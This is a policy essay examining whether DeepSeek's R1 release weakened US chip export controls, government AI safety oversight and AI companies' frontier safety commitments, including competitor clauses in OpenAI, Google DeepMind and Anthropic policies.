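In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. He said this would create American jobs and keep the country's lead in AI. Under a January 2026 BIS rule, officials would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them, subject to conditions on volume, testing and customers. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, more than three times the original limit, so this was the largest loosening since the controls began.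 But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency, and its resistance to imports had much of the effect that the American rule used to have. Chinese customs officials held up the chips, and Singh reports that Nvidia had lost access to the Chinese market by November 2026.

### The remote-access rule

The American government tightened the controls again on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China. Chip exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The rule also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

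The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. The cluster that DeepSeek described for V3 would score 32 million, so renting that many chips abroad would require a licence. But 760 H100s could complete V3's main training run in about five months. Efficient methods have made the limit less strict than it would have been for models from a few years earlier, which is consistent with Villasenor's argument.

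*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Neither this announcement nor the summary of the rule names DeepSeek. The rule's immediate background was more recent than the DeepSeek shock. Singh mentions reports that the Commerce Department had failed to stop Nvidia chips from reaching China, and the alarm in Washington after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. A former OpenAI researcher had also claimed that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they couldn't legally import.

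BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. BIS now also maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised lawyers who had read its earlier advice.

Reuters published the first account of the rule's effects in late November, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model that month but had not finished training it. One source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents its training chips and prefers overseas providers, so it expected the usual six months between its major models to become 12 or more if it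 lost all access to foreign compute. Its next model, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

All of this comes from people Reuters did not name, and most of it is a forecast. Neither company responded to Reuters' questions. Z.ai was already behind schedule when the rule took effect, and a source blamed this partly on American companies' defences against distillation. Existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, and Moonshot was looking for compute in Europe. Z.ai also released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size. Still, Moonshot's reported plans are the clearest sign so far of a chip restriction slowing a leading Chinese developer.

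### How far the controls weakened

Political support for the controls wavered after January 2025 but did not collapse. The government weakened the controls by abandoning the diffusion rule and agreeing to sell China much better chips, but by November 2026 it had also restricted foreign data centres more explicitly than before R1. Its stated reasons for loosening were burdens on business, relations with allies, trade talks and the wish to keep China buying American. It never said that R1 had proved chips unimportant. DeepSeek more visibly influenced the people who wanted tighter rules.

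The controls probably lost some practical effect between R1's release and the remote-access rule, mainly because Chinese companies rented more chips abroad, which they had started doing before R1. More efficient training also reduced what the controls could prevent, but training had been getting more efficient for years, and R1 did not noticeably speed that up. R1 exposed a gap in the 2022 rules that officials had closed 15 months earlier, but many people took R1 as proof that the current rules didn't work.

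Weaker belief in the American lead did not cause a clear retreat from export controls. Some people concluded from R1 that the controls were useless, and others that they were urgent. The second group got the first change it wanted, the H20 restriction of April 2025, but trade policy later undid it.

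## How the language of a race affected government safety policy

The debate about government oversight, the second safeguard, was more one-sided than the debate about export controls. The dominant argument was that if China had almost caught up, the United States could not risk rules that slowed its own companies. On 11 February 2025, about three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance told world leaders in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The federal government turned against safety rules that year but remained interested in testing, while California and New York passed their own safety laws.

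### Three claims about a race

People who use race framing to argue against safety rules usually combine three claims:

1. The United States and China are in a race to build advanced AI.
2. DeepSeek made that race closer.
3. A closer race requires less safety regulation.

The first is at least partly true, because Chinese leaders do talk about AI as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes President Xi Jinping's 2018 instruction that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. But the two countries may have different goals. OpenAI and other American companies talk about being first to artificial general intelligence. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers do not have this goal and mainly want to use AI in areas like manufacturing, healthcare, research and government. DeepSeek's founder does want to build general intelligence, so a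 Chinese company may be in a race that its government cares about much less.

The second claim was true in January 2025. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the day after the sell-off that the United States was three to six months ahead and that Chinese companies were catching up fast. His estimate of the lead was good by Epoch AI's measure.

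The third claim doesn't follow from the first two. Suppose that a safety rule costs the United States d months of its lead, that each month of lead is worth v to national security, and that the rule prevents harm worth r. Then the rule makes the country less secure only if

v × d > r

A closer race might make the American lead more valuable, but it doesn't show how much of that lead a safety rule would lose or how much harm the rule would prevent. Requiring a company to publish its test results may shorten the lead by a few days, while requiring it to protect its model weights from theft could lengthen the lead. Even a long delay may shorten the lead only slightly, because it also holds up Chinese developers who copy American models. A close race is therefore a reason for less regulation only if safety rules do more harm by shortening the lead than they prevent.

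Some politicians have accepted that America is in a race without concluding that it must not regulate. In his farewell address, five days before R1 came out, President Biden insisted that America and not China must lead in AI, but he also warned that AI could create new threats unless safeguards were in place. Abiri calls the opposite view the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its adherents believe that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. In the inequality above, v × d would exceed r for every rule, however little it slowed development and however bad the harm it was meant to prevent. Few people would defend that explicitly, but a politician who argues against regulation only on the grounds that America must win is relying on something close to it.

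Talk of an AI race predates DeepSeek's R1, which gave it a vivid example. Abiri dates the rhetoric's influence on AI policy to 2022, and cites a technology trade group that warned the Senate in 2023 that excessive regulation would hand an advantage to "authoritarian nations".

### What officials and companies said after R1

Trump first responded to DeepSeek on the evening of 27 January, in a speech to House Republicans near Miami. He called it "a wake-up call for our industries", which should be "laser-focused on competing to win". Meyer (2025), who quotes him, thought the news had blindsided the administration just as it had investors. But Trump did not sound alarmed. Townhall reports that he said cheaper methods could be a good thing, because companies would spend less for the same result, and that he promised to "unleash our tech companies". According to The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A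 Wake-Up Call’*, he also reminded his audience that, the week before, he had signed an order revoking Biden's AI rules. He discussed deregulation and DeepSeek in the same speech, but presented the deregulation as something he had already done.

Vance made a fuller case in Paris. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he says that he has come to discuss "AI opportunity", that such conferences tend to be "too risk averse", and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it is taking off. His reasons were mostly economic. He argued that restrictions would unfairly protect established companies, and that European privacy law had already imposed such high legal costs on small firms that some blocked European users. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" for its success, and estimated that over half of the roughly $700 billion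 the world would spend on AI in 2028 would go to the United States.

Rivalry with other countries was still part of the speech. Vance warned against authoritarian regimes that use AI for military and surveillance purposes, and said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", a line that The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* quoted first. He never mentioned DeepSeek. He described the United States as the leader in AI and said the administration intended to keep it that way, so his argument did not depend on China having caught up.

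OpenAI used DeepSeek to argue against safety laws in its 13 March 2025 response to the White House's request for ideas for a national AI plan. OpenAI (2025) wrote that R1 was noteworthy less for its abilities, which were "at best on par with several US models", than as a gauge of the competition, and that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It then listed China's advantages, including that American states were passing AI laws they could enforce more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills proposed in the states that year. It asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on the security of frontier models (the most capable ones) in exchange for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that only Congress could override the state laws.

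OpenAI's own example of such a state law, California's SB 1047, weakens the argument. The bill would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, four months before R1 came out, so it can't have helped DeepSeek catch up. At most, DeepSeek's progress made future state laws look more harmful. OpenAI may have wanted the exemption regardless of DeepSeek. It wrote that its regulatory proposals derived from an economic blueprint it had published in January, a week before R1's release, and the public summary on its website (OpenAI, 2025) made the same case against state laws without naming DeepSeek.

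Other companies drew different conclusions from the same rivalry. Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission to the White House. Google, like OpenAI, wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic argued that Nvidia's H20 chip was well suited to the kind of training behind R1 and should no longer go to China, as The Decoder reports. It also wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, so for Anthropic a narrower lead was a reason for more testing. (Anthropic wasn't against all deregulation. It asked officials to remove barriers to AI deployment and warned that a shortage of energy could drive developers abroad.)

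In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan, announcing on the White House's *AI Action Plan* website that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan's introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), invoked the American victory in the space race. In an accompanying statement, quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan did not name DeepSeek, although six months earlier the company had been the main reason to doubt American technological dominance.

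The plan's measures are more mixed than its rhetoric. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, review the previous administration's consumer-protection investigations, and consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI money. But it also commits the government to testing whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it includes a research programme on how models work internally and how to control them. Institutions that receive federal research money could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The administration wanted this rule enforced because it did not trust voluntary promises.

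The administration drew one of its reasons for testing from the race itself: because America leads, the risks in American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. A shorter lead would make testing more urgent, since the government would have fewer months to prepare. The administration thus used the race to argue for more oversight in the same document that treats regulation as a handicap.

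| Text | Date in 2025 | Names DeepSeek? | Position on safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's speech near Miami | 27 January | Yes | Praises the repeal of Biden's rules |
| Vance's speech in Paris | 11 February | No | Wants light regulation at home and abroad |
| OpenAI's submission | 13 March | Yes | Wants voluntary federal testing instead of state safety laws |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July | No | Wants fewer rules but more government testing |

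### Paris and the safety institutes

The Paris summit was the third in a series on AI safety that Britain started in 2023. France widened the agenda to jobs, investment and the environment. About 60 countries, including China, signed a closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed Vance's speech at the summit as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety problem.

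The refusal to sign the statement is weaker evidence of a retreat from safety than it looks. The statement imposed no duties on anyone, so two countries staying out removed no protection. The British government also complained that the text was vague about global governance and inadequate on national security, nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint.

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In March, OpenAI had suggested "reimagining" the American institute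 as a single point of contact between companies and the federal government, and CAISI's role was similar.

In both countries, the word "safety" had become a political liability. The institutes lost official backing for work on social harms but kept the job of testing models for the most dangerous abilities. Under the Action Plan, CAISI tests frontier models together with their developers, looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and checks Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. Its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 came out of this work.

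Before and after the name changes, neither institute could force a company to hand over a model. The institutes would have become less effective if officials had tested fewer models or learned less about them, but the new names are not evidence that this happened. DeepSeek's influence is clearest in the American institute's added task of examining Chinese models.

### The moratorium on state laws

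The most serious attempt to turn the race argument into law was a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives passed it on 22 May 2025 as one clause in Trump's budget bill. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. Earlier that month, Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the hearing he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

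The House vote doesn't show that a majority of members found this persuasive, because the clause was part of a huge tax and spending bill, which passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have opposed it.

In the Senate, supporters rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal funds. Many state attorneys general and Republican governors objected because they wanted states to keep their powers to protect children, artists and consumers. Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed to shorten the ban to five years, but Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

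The ban was less unpopular than that number suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain. But its supporters had needed only a simple majority in a chamber their party controlled, and five months after the DeepSeek shock they could not get one. Appeals to the race with China did not overcome worries about children, copyright and states' rights.

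Three weeks later, the administration tried again in the Action Plan, proposing to limit federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI rules but promising not to interfere with "prudent laws". In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Laws that went the other way

California passed the first American safety law aimed specifically at frontier models, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since adopted a frontier-AI law.

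The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. European lawmakers had adopted these rules in 2024, before R1 was released, so their start in 2025 shows only that the EU did not abandon them afterward. The rules apply to any company that offers its models in Europe, including Chinese companies, which weakens the complaint that safety rules burden only companies in the places that adopt them.

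These laws use training compute to identify the models that need the most attention, so more efficient training does cause a problem here. The EU presumes that a model warrants the stricter duties if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and SB 53's threshold is 10^26. V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, if DeepSeek reported its figures honestly, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. An American company could build a model as good as V3 in the same way and escape most of these duties. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it would first have to notice it. More efficient training can therefore weaken oversight even where political support for it grows. However, the largest developers have since moved well above both thresholds.

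The state laws count against the fourth premise, that the layers weakened after R1. On 20 January 2025 no American state had a safety law for frontier models in force, and California's governor had recently rejected one. State regulation is now clearly stronger. At the federal level, support for safety rules fell and the reporting duties that Biden had imposed on developers ended. California's law replaces part of the lost federal supervision, because companies there must now disclose their safety plans whoever is president.

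The premise is therefore true of federal rules, doubtful for federal testing, and false for the states. The layer did weaken if government oversight means only federal oversight. But safety depends on whether developers face scrutiny, whichever level of government provides it, and by that broader measure oversight moved from federal to state government more than it shrank. If all government oversight had depended on belief in a large American lead, state legislators should have lost interest along with the White House, but they read the same news about DeepSeek and went ahead.

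### Whether less regulation buys security

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing and that national security should come first. He then asks whether cutting safety rules would make anyone more secure. His answer has three parts, which roughly match the three quantities in the inequality.

- **The lead does not last.** Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If others can copy an advance within months, an extra month of lead is worth little.
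- **Good rules cost little time.** He argues that companies work faster when they know what the law expects, that unclear liability makes them hesitate, and that investors often prefer regulated markets. He draws on research into environmental law, where a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found generally small effects on competitiveness.
- **The harms are large.** In the near term he worries about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, then about biological weapons, and eventually about artificial general intelligence that nobody can control. When each country drops its safeguards to outrun the others, all of them become more vulnerable, hence the title.

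The first argument is right that deregulation could not make a lead permanent, but deregulation might still help to maintain a lead of several months. American companies lost each advantage but kept gaining new ones, which is why Epoch AI still found an average American lead of seven months.

The second argument rests on evidence from factories and cars, and AI rules could turn out to be more expensive. Even a clearly written law delays a company if it requires official approval. Abiri's account of Chinese policy is more persuasive than his environmental examples. In 2023 Beijing relaxed its draft rules for generative AI and dropped a general licensing requirement, but it still made providers of public services file their algorithms and undergo security assessments. DeepSeek became a serious competitor under these rules. Much of the Chinese regime is about political control and offers little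 protection from dangerous AI, so it is a poor model for safety law, but it does suggest that a country can regulate its AI companies and still catch up.

The best reply to Abiri is that a strict American rule could increase the total risk. The rule would not bind a developer in Hangzhou, and if it delayed American models or made them worse, customers might switch to Chinese models with weaker protections. OpenAI claimed in its submission that DeepSeek's models were already more likely to explain illegal activities such as identity fraud.

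The reply also holds if technical leads are short. Customers who build their products on American models may stay with them for years, so a head start of a few months could bring lasting influence over standards. The White House made this point when it said that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set those standards. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* argues that fifty different state laws would put that influence at risk, and cites DeepSeek as a reason to avoid fragmented regulation. Supporters of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technology without asking first, add that regulators cannot foresee which uses will prove valuable. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance for this approach.

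A few months could matter enormously if the first country to build very advanced AI can use it to pull further ahead. In that case v is very high, and even a short delay is dangerous.

This is a good case against slow approval procedures and conflicting state requirements. It is much weaker against a single national rule that makes companies test their models and report the results, since that takes little time. The argument about a decisive lead can also support safety rules. An AI system powerful enough to settle a contest between countries would be powerful enough to do terrible damage if its developers made a mistake, so r rises with v. Neither Abiri nor his opponents have measured how many months a typical safety rule takes off a country's lead, and their disagreement depends largely on that number.

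### Third Way's prediction

On 10 February 2025, the day before Vance's speech, the centre-left think tank Third Way published *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release*, a list of consequences it expected from R1. Third Way wrote that accelerationism "may become Republican orthodoxy". Accelerationism is the view that speeding up AI is a moral duty and that slowing it down for safety is wrong. Third Way also wrote that a bipartisan consensus in favour of guardrails might suffer, and that AI policy would concentrate on development and innovation.

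The prediction about priorities was right. Vance delivered much of what it described within a day, and the Action Plan is mostly about building faster. The prediction about orthodoxy was right about the White House's tone but wrong about the party. Republican governors opposed the moratorium, a Republican senator sank the compromise, and every Republican in the Senate but one voted to remove what was left of it. The administration also kept money in its plan for biosecurity, model testing and research on controlling AI, which a strict accelerationist would have cut.

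Third Way attributed the coming change partly to R1 and partly to the growing influence of Marc Andreessen and similar investors in the Republican coalition, as well as Vance's circle of technology advisers. Those people already held their views and had access to the new administration before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

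## How AI companies' safety commitments responded to a new competitor

The third safeguard is the safety commitments that AI companies write for themselves. A cheap new competitor might weaken these sooner than any law, because companies can rewrite them when they like and lose customers if they move more slowly than their rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both revised their safety policies within three months of R1's release. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development if it could not make a model safe. None of the three gave DeepSeek as a reason, and Anthropic had written a clause about careless rivals three months before R1 came out.

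### What a frontier safety policy promises

A frontier safety policy is a document in which a developer says what it will do if its models become dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such policies. The company typically names the abilities that would make a model dangerous (capability thresholds), describes the safeguards such a model needs, and promises to hold the model back if the safeguards are not ready.

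OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". For weapons, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human involvement. In that case OpenAI promises to halt development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

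OpenAI runs automated tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and sometimes follows them with slower evaluations by human experts. An internal group reviews the results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders then decide, overseen by a committee of the board, and outsiders have no vote. California law now requires large developers to publish a safety plan but lets them choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

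### How a promise comes to depend on the least careful rival

A competitor clause makes one company's safeguards depend on the behaviour of companies it does not control, and the promise becomes weaker as the number of those companies grows.

Suppose a company will delay a dangerous model only while every rival with a comparable model has strong safeguards. If it has four such rivals, and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting that condition, the chance that all four do is 0.8^4, or 41%. If a fifth company then catches up, with only a 10% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all five do is 4%. The promise to delay is now nearly worthless, even though the first four rivals are as careful as before and no company has changed its policy.

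Cheap training lets more companies reach the level at which they count as rivals. R1 itself, however, could not have triggered OpenAI's clause. When OpenAI published the clause in April 2025, it said that even its own most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. R1 was roughly level with o1, so it presumably fell short too. But R1 did show that a company outside the usual group could come close to the best American models and publish the weights, after which the company could not enforce any safeguards.

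### What OpenAI and Google wrote

OpenAI's clause covers a rival that develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area, but only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has done this and judges that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is. In the shorter version on its website, OpenAI mentions only a rival that "releases" such a system, which makes the clause sound slightly narrower than it is.

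Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the internal group judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not attach the clause's conditions to this judgement, so a careless rival could lead OpenAI to lower its standard without announcing it.

Google DeepMind changed its wording more than once. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), the company wrote that if safeguards were not ready in time it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps to keep dangerous models from being released without protection. The main text had no clause about competitors. In the second version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company wrote that a response plan "may involve" a hold. It also wrote that its adoption of the whole set of protocols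 might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

That second version came out on 4 February 2025, eight days after the worst of the sell-off. The timing alone does not show that Google was responding to DeepSeek, because a new version was due about then anyway. Google had said in May 2024 that it aimed to have the framework working by early 2025, and companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that month to publish such policies before the Paris summit of February 2025. It is not publicly known whether Google added the sentence about other companies before or after 20 January.

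By September, Google had removed the sentence threatening to abandon the framework. The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), instead makes rivals a factor in each decision about a model that people could misuse. If other public models are just as capable and have few protections, Google reasons, releasing its own adds little risk. Google can also accept weaker protection against theft of the weights than it recommends, for instance if other companies protect similar models no better. These tests let Google take account of careless rivals while keeping the framework. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) retains both.

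### Anthropic before and after version 3.0

Anthropic's promise was the strictest of the three. Under the May 2025 version, Anthropic had to "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that the required safeguards were in place. It could use temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

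A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* made this promise less absolute than people tended to think. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, while acknowledging the overall danger and pressing the US government to regulate. A commentary called *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quoted the footnote among the changes, so the exception was public before anyone had heard of R1. Anthropic's change log lists no removal of the footnote in either of the two 2025 updates.

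Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, made the earlier exception the general rule. Anthropic now commits to delaying "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

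| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Must delay | Must delay |
| Rivals are level and all careful | Must delay | Must delay until it matches them |
| A rival is level and careless | May lower its requirements | Need not delay |
| Rivals are level and nobody knows how careful they are | Must delay | Need not delay |

The policy rewrite matters most in the last row, because companies seldom know how well their rivals protect unreleased models. The new policy changes that uncertainty from a reason to delay into a reason not to.

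Some promises still do not depend on what other companies do. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against weapons misuse, such as filters that check questions and answers, and publish reports on the risks of its models. If comparisons with other developers' models play a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and an independent trust must explicitly approve the report. After readers asked whether the company could still stop voluntarily, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, though this did not commit it to pausing. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the two listed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer.

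The key wording on delay and on rivals is as follows.

| Policy | On delay | On rivals |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "we would put on hold" deployment or development, or take other steps | No clause in the main text |
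| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A plan "may involve" a hold | Adoption "may depend" on whether others "adopt similar protocols" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Review of the safeguards before release | If others have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our release is likely low" |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling" | Might lower its requirements, by the footnote of October 2024 |
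| Anthropic, February 2026 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | The delay applies only if Anthropic leads or all rivals are careful |

Version 3.0 comes closest of any text to stating the second premise, that safeguards depend on belief in a lead, because it explicitly ends a duty to delay when the lead ends. But that lead is Anthropic's over any competitor, so OpenAI or Google could end it as easily as DeepSeek could, even if China were ten years behind.

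### The reasons the companies gave

OpenAI explained that an unprotected model from a rival could raise the risk to the world so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would make less difference. It listed "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models" among its general reasons for the new framework, but didn't name DeepSeek or China. A month earlier, OpenAI had featured DeepSeek prominently in its submission to the White House, so it was willing to mention the company where that helped its case. The omission is still only weak evidence, because a policy meant to last for years would be an odd place to single out one rival.

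Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", in which one company's precautions lose much of their value unless others take them too. Anthropic gave the same reason a year later, and added that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". None of these explanations mentions DeepSeek or Chinese competition either.

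The timing suggests that R1 did not prompt Anthropic's rewrite. Version 3.0 came thirteen months after R1, and the company updated its policy twice in between without mentioning competitors. In March 2025 it added thresholds. In May it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that the models concerned did not require it. Anthropic's own progress created a more immediate pressure. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, the company reported that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old policy was about to become much more demanding. This explanation for the rewrite is an inference, but it fits the dates better than a response to DeepSeek does.

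Other changes had little to do with rivals. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory to voluntary testing for the risk that a model could spread disinformation. But in September, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. If competition had driven every revision, the companies would probably have dropped the same things.

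### Faster releases and shorter tests

One direct statement links R1 to a change in a company's behaviour. On 27 January 2025, the day of the sell-off, Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price, that it was invigorating to have a new competitor, and that "we will pull up some releases". He did not say which releases or how much sooner they would come.

Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small and relatively cheap reasoning model, but the dates give no sign that the company brought this release forward. Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 came out, that o3-mini was finished and would ship in about two weeks, and it shipped exactly two weeks later. In the same post he thanked the outside researchers who had tested the model for safety, so their testing was over before R1 was public.

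In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper's sources, people familiar with the testing, attributed the hurry to competitive pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also mentions reports that OpenAI had shortened its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4.

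That comparison starts with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, almost two years before R1, so it cannot show how much of the shortening in testing time came after January 2025. It also cannot separate DeepSeek's effect from that of Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which were all competing with OpenAI for the same customers. Testing times of days and months are not strictly comparable either, since a team that has tested several similar models can reuse its tests.

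OpenAI explains in its new framework that it changed its testing because progress in reasoning let it improve models more often with less training, and it wanted automated tests that could keep pace. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI was relying more heavily on such tests to speed up product development, although it had not abandoned human testing. This fits the Financial Times' account fairly well. The technical advance that made R1 possible also shortened the time between American releases, and would have done so even if DeepSeek had never existed.

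| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Altman said R1 would make OpenAI bring releases forward | Documented, in his own words |
| o3-mini came out early because of R1 | Inferred, and unlikely given the announced date |
| OpenAI gave testers much less time than for GPT-4 | Reported from unnamed people |
| R1 caused the shorter tests | Inferred, with no direct evidence |
| OpenAI added its competitor clause because of R1 | Inferred from the timing |

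Company commitments weakened after R1 by the test of political support, because OpenAI added a competitor clause and Google made its promise to hold back models less definite. Anthropic weakened its commitments much later. Whether the commitments also lost practical effect is harder to establish. OpenAI probably tested some models for less time, but Anthropic's protections against weapons misuse were stronger by early 2026 than a year before. No company is known to have announced lowering its safeguards under a competitor clause.

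### Three companies and one careless rival

Even an unused clause can be dangerous if several companies have one, because a company that relaxes its safeguards becomes a careless rival to the others. Here is an invented case. Companies A, B and C each have a dangerous model and protect it fully, which counts as 10 on a scale of protection. Their clauses differ:

- A may relax once one rival has weaker safeguards than its own.
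- B may relax once two rivals do.
- C may relax only once all three of its rivals do.

Company D then releases an equally dangerous model with no safeguards.

| Step | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D releases its model | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A relaxes because of D | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B relaxes because of A and D | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C relaxes because of A, B and D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

C had the strictest clause and would not have relaxed its safeguards because of D alone. This is a cascade because B and C would have kept their safeguards if A had. The decline could also continue below 5, because a score of 1 would still satisfy a promise to stay more protective than D.

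If all three companies had A's clause, D's release would let them all relax their commitments at once, without waiting for each other, which would be a common-cause failure. The real policies look more like this case, because a single careless rival can trigger OpenAI's clause and cancel Anthropic's duty to match careful competitors.

Verification is the most useful way to keep companies from relaxing their safeguards. If independent testers find that D's model falls short of the dangerous threshold, as R1 probably did, A has no reason to relax its safeguards, and B and C never have to decide whether to relax theirs. This holds whether the companies would have relaxed one after another or all in response to D. OpenAI commits to confirming such facts rigorously, but it does not say that anyone else has to agree.

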